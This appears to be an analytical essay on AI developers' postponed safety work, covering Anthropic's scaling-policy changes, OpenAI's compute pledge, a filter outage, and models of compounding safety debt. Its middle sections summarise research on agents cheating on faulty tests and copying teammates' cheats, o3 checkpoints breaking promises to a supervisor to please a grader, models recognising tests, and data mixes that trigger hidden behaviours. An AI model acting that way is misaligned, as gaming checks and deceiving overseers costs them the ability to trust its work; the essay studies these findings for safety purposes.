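The roadmap replaced some stronger promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under earlier versions, the company committed to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready for more capable models.

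Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic described the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but promised to grade its progress on them openly. It still commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

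Anthropic turned other work into recommendations for the whole industry. These include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment, and a strong argument for the safety of models that can automate AI research. Anthropic will pursue these aims but can't promise to meet them alone.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund describe a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive work or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible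 Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he also felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

Critics worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Williams and Freund argue that breaking the old commitment would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators, but that publishing a report admitting high risk won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

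However, the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. It included an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, and Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause. They first reacted negatively to the change but came to prefer an honest plan to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They would still like it to make some binding commitments that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

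The new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each level of capability, alongside what it thinks the industry would need to do to keep the risk low. Where the plan falls short, the difference is close to a safety gap as Wallich and Douglas define it. By publishing this comparison, Anthropic makes unfinished work easier to see and partly solves the problem of deciding what safety approach a system "needs". But Anthropic is no longer obliged to close the gap, which makes the work easier to leave undone and weakens the comparison with a financial liability.

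A developer can also postpone work by changing the event that triggers it. In February, Anthropic promised extra protections once its models could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new weapons capable of a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. In May, it changed the trigger to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which it thought reflected the threat better. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believed in August that its models might significantly help such teams but didn't meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, the extra protections might already have been due. Anthropic's October roadmap still uses the February wording, so it sets a different trigger from the policy for the same work.

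In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may well have been right, but a ledger should keep the original deadline next to the new one. Otherwise, a developer could remove overdue work from the ledger by changing the dates.

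### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised an amount of resources instead of a result. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

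OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to alignment work. Outsiders couldn't check the pledge without knowing how much computing power that was and what counted as alignment work. The amount was also fixed, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

A ledger entry for this pledge would need to list the computing power promised and delivered each year. Those figures wouldn't show whether OpenAI had solved any of the problem, since a team could use all its computing power and learn little. But readers would have seen any shortfall well before the team broke up.

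### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's schedule did not include the most serious gap in its published record. The company uses AI filters to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the same report, also describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier.

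The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the filters and stopped the system from logging the conversations for review. Detection took up to eleven months, which matters for the containment test because someone could have used dangerous instructions long before then. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking such weapons.

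Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

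Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The search is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 detects dangerous conversations, and reading the flagged ones can't show how many it missed.

Anthropic thought it had already done this work, so nobody there had decided to postpone it, and a list of unfinished work could not have included the missing filters. A routine test on every platform might have caught them. In such a test, staff send a harmless request designed to trigger the filters and check that it gets blocked. This would probably take very little effort compared with the risk of running without the filters.

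Anthropic also corrected its earlier assessment. Its February report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low", which Anthropic now believes should have been "low". Companies similarly restate their accounts when they find an error in an earlier year. Anthropic also warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and had already found another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

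Publishing all this probably made Anthropic look worse than companies that published less. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but wouldn't have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. The Next Web wrote that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by the number of gaps they disclose would therefore reward developers for disclosing less. Comparing how many gaps each developer found on its own, and how long it took to find them, would be fairer, though Anthropic would not do especially well on that measure either.

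### Holding the model back

A developer that knows its safeguards aren't ready can delay the model's release instead of the safety work. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests and showed more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

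OpenAI protected the public from GPT-6.1's weaknesses by shelving the model, but it did not necessarily fix them. If GPT-6.2 has any of the same weaknesses, its ledger should list them with their original dates. Otherwise, a problem that had lasted through three models would look new in each one.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, attributed the delay to the risk that people would misuse the model or that it would take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Johnson reports that Anthropic had found its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model. That limit reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic's own policy identifies AI companies as the places where a misaligned model could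 do serious damage soonest.

Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this delay. The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, although it clarified in April that it could still choose to pause. The delay is therefore some evidence against the fear that, without a binding rule, Anthropic would always release on schedule. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than pausing development, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers infeasible and undesirable.

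Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A deadline like this is better than an open-ended promise to fix the filters after release, because the company loses revenue for every week the work is late. But Anthropic will decide for itself whether the filters are good enough. To check that decision, outsiders would need to know what standard the filters had to meet, preferably before the company announces they have met it.

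## Does postponed safety risk compound?

Nobody has shown that postponed safety work compounds in the strict sense of growing in proportion to what has already built up. Developers keep leaving new safety gaps, and testers report that some gaps are becoming more expensive to close. Researchers have found faults that spread from one AI agent to another or get stronger as training continues, but they measured how often models misbehave. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether the work of fixing those models grows in the same way.

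### Three meanings of compounding

Someone who says that safety debt compounds may only mean that a developer keeps leaving new safety work unfinished. If a developer releases a model every quarter, each with 20 staff-weeks of unfinished safety work, its debt grows by 20 staff-weeks a quarter regardless of how much debt it already had.

They may also mean that each gap takes more work to close over time. The work needed for the missing Swahili test grew from 10 days to 16 in six months. That growth is interest, but it needn't be compound interest. If the work keeps growing by one day a month, it will reach 22 days after one year and 34 after two. If it grows by the same percentage each month, about 8%, it will reach 26 days after one year and 66 after two. Both patterns fit the measurements of 10 and 16 days, so the developer needs at least a third measurement to tell them apart.

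Strictly, the debt compounds if it grows in proportion to its current size. This could happen because the cost of closing every gap rises by a steady percentage, or because existing gaps create new ones. For example, a developer might use a model with an unnoticed fault to write training data for the next model, or to check other models' work. The more such faults the first model had, the more new ones it would produce.

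### A simple model of the total

Let *D* be the work outstanding at the start of a quarter and *r* the rate at which it grows during the quarter if nobody touches it. *N* is the work in new gaps and *W* is the work that the developer completes. The total at the start of the next quarter is:

*D*(next) = *D* × (1 + *r*) + *N* − *W*

Suppose a developer starts with 100 staff-weeks of debt, adds 20 at the end of each quarter and repays nothing. The table gives its total debt in staff-weeks.

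| After | *r* = −10% | *r* = 0 | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 119 | 140 | 163 |
| 4 quarters | 134 | 180 | 239 |
| 6 quarters | 147 | 220 | 331 |
| 8 quarters | 157 | 260 | 443 |

If old work stays the same size, the total rises in a straight line. If it grows by 10% a quarter, the total more than quadruples in two years. If it shrinks by 10% a quarter, perhaps because tools keep improving, the total rises slowly and never passes 200 staff-weeks, since at that level the old work would shrink by the same 20 staff-weeks that the developer adds each quarter.

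The value of *r* matters most to a developer that plans to catch up later. Suppose new gaps add 20 staff-weeks of work a quarter, and the developer can do 40 staff-weeks of repairs in that time. If *r* is zero, it can start whenever it likes, because repairs will always reduce the total by 20 a quarter. It would clear 260 staff-weeks in just over three years. If *r* is 10%, a debt of 200 staff-weeks grows by 20 a quarter and new gaps add another 20, so the team has to work at full capacity to keep the debt at 200. Above 200, the debt grows every quarter even at full capacity. The developer in the table would reach 199 staff-weeks after three quarters and 239 after four, so it would have less than a year to start repairs.

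However, a total can accelerate without compounding. The developer could also reach 443 staff-weeks with *r* at zero if its new gaps rose steadily from 20 staff-weeks in the first quarter to about 66 in the eighth. If *r* is 10%, a staff-week of repairs at the start saves about 2.1 staff-weeks by the end of the second year, which strongly favors early repairs. If *r* is zero, it saves only one, and the developer should concentrate on creating fewer gaps with each release.

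### Pairs of gaps

Two gaps can be worse together than separately, as when a filter and a monitor both miss the same Swahili requests. A developer with *n* gaps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could combine this way. Ten gaps make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of gaps roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The number of pairs of gaps grows quickly but not exponentially. If a developer starts with no gaps and adds five a quarter, it will have 40 after eight quarters and 45 after nine, and the number of pairs will rise by 27% in that ninth quarter. Once it has 200 gaps, another five will add only 5% to the number of pairs. Under compounding, the percentage would stay the same each quarter. Most pairs will also never interact. If only one in 20 does, the developer has far fewer combinations to check, but their number grows at the same percentage rate.

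### Exposure can grow while the repair stays the same

A missing safeguard can become much more dangerous without becoming harder to add. Suppose a chatbot lacks a safeguard that an engineer could add in ten days. For each user, there is a 1 in 10 million chance per year that its absence causes $1 million of harm. With a million users, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A year later, the chatbot has four million users and can make purchases, which triples the harm from each failure. The expected harm is now $1.2 million a year, but adding the safeguard would still take the engineer ten days.

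If the number of users grows by a steady percentage, the exposure compounds for as long as that growth lasts. The debt stays at ten days of work, so a developer that recorded only the debt would see no change. Growing exposure may be what many people mean when they say that safety debt compounds. It is a good reason to hurry, but it is unrelated to *r*.

### Late fixes in ordinary software

Software engineers have long believed that a fault becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a program. For example, a small mistake in the requirements may lead to hundreds of lines of faulty code, which someone then has to find and rewrite. Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* includes a widely copied chart, drawn from projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. It shows the cost of a fix on large projects rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users.

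*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when they introduced each fault, when they removed it and how long they worked on it. The table gives the median time to fix a fault.

| Fault introduced in | Fixed at first review | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
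| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The increase for requirements looks large, but those times varied so widely that the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance. The only statistically significant increase they found was for planning faults, which took a median of 24 minutes to fix if they lasted until the first tests of the code, compared with 8 minutes at an early review.

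Menzies and colleagues also looked for the evidence behind the old belief, and almost every source they found led back to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sources for the rising cost of fixes, but only one relied on real project data, and several used invented examples. They also found other studies with sharply rising costs, including one from the telecoms company Nortel. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that on large projects a fix after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as an early one, but nobody can check those ratios because the raw figures are not public. Other studies found much smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, some less critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

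This is good evidence against a universal hundredfold rise, but it doesn't settle whether *r* is zero. Half of the 171 projects lasted 61 days or less. If the time needed for a fix grew by 10% a quarter, a 10-minute repair would take less than 11 minutes after 61 days, and nobody could have detected the difference in such variable data. All the teams also used the Team Software Process, a method that relies on frequent early reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. Repair times might rise faster for teams that review their work less carefully.

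The study also stops at delivery, so it can't show how the cost of unfinished work changes after release. A fix may cost far more after release simply because the developer has to get it to every user. That would raise the cost once, on the day of release, and would not add to *r* unless the cost kept rising afterwards.

The age of an unrepaired fault isn't evidence of compounding. Two high-risk weaknesses at the Department of Veterans Affairs persisted for well over a year, but each might have taken the same few days to repair at the end as at the beginning.

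### AI tests that cost more than they used to

Gaps in the evidence about AI models may be getting harder to close. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. They often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, so they run out of access before they can finish a thorough test. Larger tests also use more computing power.

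Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

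The price is higher because models have become too capable for the existing test, so the developer needs a new one. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models also cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a developer postponed a cybersecurity test for a year, the version it had planned to run might therefore no longer be useful.

This supports the idea that individual gaps become more expensive, but nobody gave an earlier price, so we can't use it to calculate *r*. Improvements in models also raise the costs, and would do so even for a developer with no backlog. One AI company thought that letting its own model search for new flaws on the open internet would solve Canal's problem cheaply. If that worked safely, the test could cost less.

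### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence that existing AI faults can lead to more of the same fault comes from experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design of each experiment in advance. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required.

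The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% when they could open a shared record and see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting the cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied the approach.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after that agent first cheated, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

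More cheaters produced more cheating, which looks like compounding. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, which fits either growth of about 40% a round or a steady rise of about six percentage points a round. Only the first would be compounding, and it couldn't have continued for four more rounds, because more than 100% of the agents would have been cheating.

Another of the experiments suggests that cheating is far from proportional to the number of accepted cheats in the record. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and 100% when it contained three. The first accepted cheat accounted for nearly all of the increase. Models also varied a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

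The cheating didn't last long in the networks. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In these experiments, cheating spread quickly but persisted only to a limited extent. Vaid points out that nobody knows whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set. A lasting effect would be much more serious, because each generation of agents could pass the fault to the next.

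For a ledger, it matters more whether the repair became harder as the cheating spread. Fixing the faulty test takes the same effort whether one agent or 100 agents have exploited it, but somebody would also have to find and replace all the bad code. The experiments suggest that some repairs work less well if they come late. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system hadn't labelled the earlier cheat, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. A developer that waited until after acceptance would need to do more than post the same warning. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

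Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The undesired behaviour seemed to spread through the swarm, but the foundation cautions that it isn't clear how strongly. Agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have misbehaved without it.

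### Traits that strengthen during training

Faults can also grow inside a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 by comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of one training run (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They further trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a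 supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Saved copy | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The honesty of the copy from late in training depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model also generally became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

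The fault grew with more training, but this doesn't show that the fault caused its own growth. The difference can't exceed 100 points, so it has little room to grow beyond 78. The copies had no safety training, so these figures may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues found stronger evidence that one fault can lead to another. When researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5, another model with similar training, changed far less. If a developer leaves cheating uncorrected, the model could therefore develop a broader fault as well, though apparently not every model would.

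Reward-seeking may also be hard to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that a well-behaved model and a reward-seeking one can act identically while a grader is watching. Training against bad behaviour might teach the model only what the grader wants in that situation. If so, a later repair could take more work than an earlier one, but the study didn't compare the two.

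*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during training using the Price equation, which biologists developed to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In one experiment, a very small model was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A trait that went along with high quality became more common, while one that went along with low quality became rarer.

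Selection like this can compound at first. In a simplified example, suppose 1% of a model's answers show a trait, and each training step multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.1. After 24 steps, 9% of answers show it, after 48 steps 49%, and after 72 steps 91%. The share grows by almost 10% a step at the beginning, by less than 5% a step once half the answers show the trait, and hardly at all near the end. If the trait were associated with low rewards, its share would shrink.

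Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might eventually use it to predict how common an unwanted trait will be at the end of a training run. To predict its safety debt, the developer would also need to know how much harder, if at all, the trait is to remove at 50% prevalence than at 5%, since both cases might need the same retraining.

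Training on more varied tasks might make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough, because aiming to please the grader works on every task, while most other strategies work on only a few. In the toy model, a developer that kept broadening its training would make reward-seeking more likely even if it had no such fault to begin with, so broader training is another way of adding new gaps.

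### Harmless data that becomes harmful

Some faults appear only when a developer combines two things that seem safe separately. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users without the instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still answered in English when prompts used other names.

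The extra training wasn't the reason, because another copy trained for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still gave no German answers. Even 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4% German answers. The researchers suggest that the model can't tell at first whether German goes with Michael or with number lists in general, and tends to associate it with the lists. The ordinary lists rule that out, so the model associates German with Michael instead.

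The same method can make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues paired examples of cheating with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as the untrained model. Mixing in harmless examples raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed about the same.

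These effects are interactions between data sets, not growth over time, and the researchers didn't study whether the effects increase after training. But they show how a completed check can become a safety gap again. A developer might correctly find that a data set does no harm, then add a second one that makes it dangerous. Ruling this out for every pair among 20 data sets would require testing 190 combinations, and the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of data sets. The developer could avoid much of this work by testing the final model trained on the finished mixture.

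### Fixes that get cheaper and models that retire

Several things can make *r* negative, including better tools. Menzies and colleagues suggest that late fixes may have been so expensive in the 1970s because programmers used punch cards, and that better languages and tools have since made large changes much easier. AI may also be making safety work easier, and Anthropic's automated red-teaming system is one sign of this.

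One repair may also close many gaps. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to behave well in realistic situations from fields such as health and education, to test whether traits like truthfulness would carry over to other situations. A developer could close gaps it hasn't found yet if such traits carry over reliably, but will have to work through the gaps one at a time if they carry over only weakly.

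Developers also retire old models, which removes some faults. Suppose each open gap becomes 10% more expensive every quarter, but retiring models removes 15% of the debt. The remaining debt is 1.1 × 0.85, or 93.5% of what it was, so *r* is −6.5% even though every remaining gap is becoming more expensive.

Retiring a model closes a safety gap only if the next model doesn't have the same fault. Developers often build a new model from an older one or reuse the same training methods, so they may carry over much of the debt. A ledger should count a gap as closed by retirement only after somebody has tested the replacement model for the same fault. A developer also can't retire a model that other people have already downloaded.

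### Will future AI do the work?

The most far-reaching argument for waiting is that AI itself will soon do most of the safety work. If AI can write code, run experiments and find faults with less staff time each year, a developer that does the work now will spend more staff time on it than one that waits. Suppose a repair takes 100 staff-weeks today and that figure falls by 20% a quarter. A developer that waits two years will need about 17 staff-weeks for the repair and can spend the other 83 on something more urgent.

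This is a reasonable argument about how much work the repair takes, and it may be especially strong for unsolved problems. If nobody knows how to catch covert sandbagging, a thousand staff-weeks today might achieve nothing, while a better research tool might later make the problem manageable.

However, a cheap repair in two years would leave people exposed until then. If a gap has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each quarter, there is about a 15% chance of at least one accident in eight quarters, and the repair wouldn't undo the harm. Waiting for a cheaper method makes much more sense if the developer reduces the exposure first, as the Dronology team did when it postponed landing on the boat.

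AI may also help developers create new gaps faster. Suppose a developer adds 20 staff-weeks of gaps a quarter and closes 15, so its debt grows by 5. If AI makes it four times faster at both, it will add 80 and close 60, and its debt will grow by 20. The developer benefits only if it uses AI to speed up safety work more than releases.

Finally, the developer has to be able to trust the AI that does the work. A reward-seeking model might produce a safeguard that satisfies the grader without making anyone safer, and people might not notice. The developer should therefore first make sure it can check the work, because that is one of the few jobs it can't safely leave for the AI to do later.

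### What would settle the value of r

A developer could estimate *r* from its own records by rearranging the formula:

*r* = (closing total − new gaps + work done) / opening total − 1

Suppose it starts a quarter with 200 staff-weeks of debt and ends with 215. During the quarter it adds 30 staff-weeks of new gaps and closes 25. Then *r* is (215 − 30 + 25) / 200 − 1, or 5%.

That figure depends on what the developer counts as new. If 10 of the 30 staff-weeks came from gaps that an older gap had created, those 10 belong in *r*, which rises to 10%. The developer would have to record the cause of each new gap, and people could easily disagree about, for example, whether a model learned to cheat because of an old fault in its training data or because the developer gave it harder tasks.

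The developer would also need to estimate the same gaps repeatedly, including gaps that nobody had worked on. Otherwise it could mistake a change in the mix of gaps for growth. Suppose it has five gaps that would take 2 weeks each and five that would take 10 weeks each, for an average of 6 weeks. If the team closes the easy ones first, the average rises to 10 weeks, even though no gap has become harder to close.

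First estimates of how long a repair will take are often too low. A developer that corrected them a year later might mistake the increase for interest on the postponed work. It would help if the same people made the estimates each time, without seeing their earlier answers, and if the developer compared the estimates with the time that finished repairs took.

To show that the debt compounds, the developer would also need to check, over several quarters, whether systems with twice as much debt gained twice as much new debt from interest and from gaps caused by older gaps. If every system gained about the same amount regardless of its existing debt, the debt would be growing, but not in proportion to its size.

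No AI developer seems to have published a series like this. It would separate interest from new gaps, much as companies separate the unwinding of a discount from other increases in a provision. A developer with a year of debt cards could make a first estimate of *r* from four quarterly figures, but it would need more systems or a longer record to tell whether the debt grows by a steady percentage or a steady amount.

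## Can postponed safety work be given a price?

A developer can usually price a repair it knows how to make, but it can only price the harm from leaving a gap open within a very wide range. That range may be enough to decide what to fix first, but it is a poor basis for an insurance premium. The developer's own estimate of the harm will probably be too low, because other people bear much of the harm and a company can't lose more than it owns.

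### Three different amounts

The "cost" of a safety gap may mean the debt (the cost of closing the gap), the exposure for each year it stays open, or the capital a company would need to survive if the worst happened.

These amounts can differ widely. Suppose a house has faulty wiring that an electrician could replace for $8,000. Each year there is a 0.2% chance of a fire that would destroy the house, which would cost $400,000 to rebuild, so the exposure is $800 a year. An owner who saved $800 a year would be far short of the rebuilding cost after a fire.

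### Pricing one gap

Suppose an AI agent that manages money for other companies has a weak safeguard. The developer's engineers think repairing it would cost between $2 million and $20 million. They estimate that the chance of a serious incident is between 0.1% and 5% a year, and that one would cause between $10 million and $10 billion in harm. The table gives the yearly exposure at each extreme.

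| Chance per year | If an incident costs $10 million | If an incident costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 5% | $500,000 | $500 million |

The highest figure is 50,000 times the lowest, mostly because the size of the loss varies by a factor of 1,000, while the probability varies by a factor of 50. Even if the developer learned the exact probability, its estimate of the exposure would still span a factor of 1,000.

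A developer that plans around the middle of the range can underestimate its average loss by a factor of eight. Suppose it thinks each doubling within its ranges is equally likely, so that a loss of $10 million to $20 million is as likely as one of $5 billion to $10 billion. Its exposure is then equally likely to be above or below about $2.2 million a year, but the average is about $18 million because a few very bad combinations raise it.

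The capital depends much less on the probability. The developer would need $10 billion to pay for the worst incident whether its chance is 0.1% or 5%. If the developer accepts a 0.5% chance of ruin each year, it could hold nothing against a 0.1% risk. But that limit applies to the whole company. Ten unrelated gaps with a 0.1% chance each would add up to about 1%, so the developer would have to hold capital against them.

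### What such a wide range can decide

A month of exposure costs between about $800 and $42 million, so the developer can't use this range to decide whether to delay a release that would earn $10 million a month.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to find out next. If an incident can't cost more than $10 million, the exposure is at most $500,000 a year, and even the cheapest repair would take at least four years to pay for itself. If an incident would cost $10 billion, the most expensive repair would pay for itself within two years, even at the lowest probability. The developer should therefore study the size of the loss before it spends much on estimating the probability.

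It may also be able to limit the loss. If it restricts the agent to small accounts until the repair is ready, so that an incident can't cost more than $100 million, the top of the range falls from $500 million a year to $5 million. This restriction is worth considering even without a better estimate of the probability.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a five-level scale of risk estimates that dates from 1996. At the lowest level, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At the highest, the analyst draws a family of curves showing how likely each amount of harm is and how much confidence to place in each estimate. The table above is well below the highest level, but many of its uses don't require anything better.

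### Attempts to model the risk

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that are too rare to count. In 1975, a large American study of reactor safety broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. It depends on engineers being able to identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance, but a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best current method.

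The most detailed attempt so far covers cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would do $50 million of harm a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the harm would rise about fivefold, to $253 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who guessed twice the true value for each number would estimate the harm at 16 times the true figure.

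Murray and colleagues first used past incidents and expert reviews to estimate each factor, assuming attackers got little or no help from AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests. One test, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and the other, BountyBench, uses 40 real software flaws.

To get those estimates, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again. A full set would have been 50 estimates per expert per round. The process takes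 weeks or months. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken far too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

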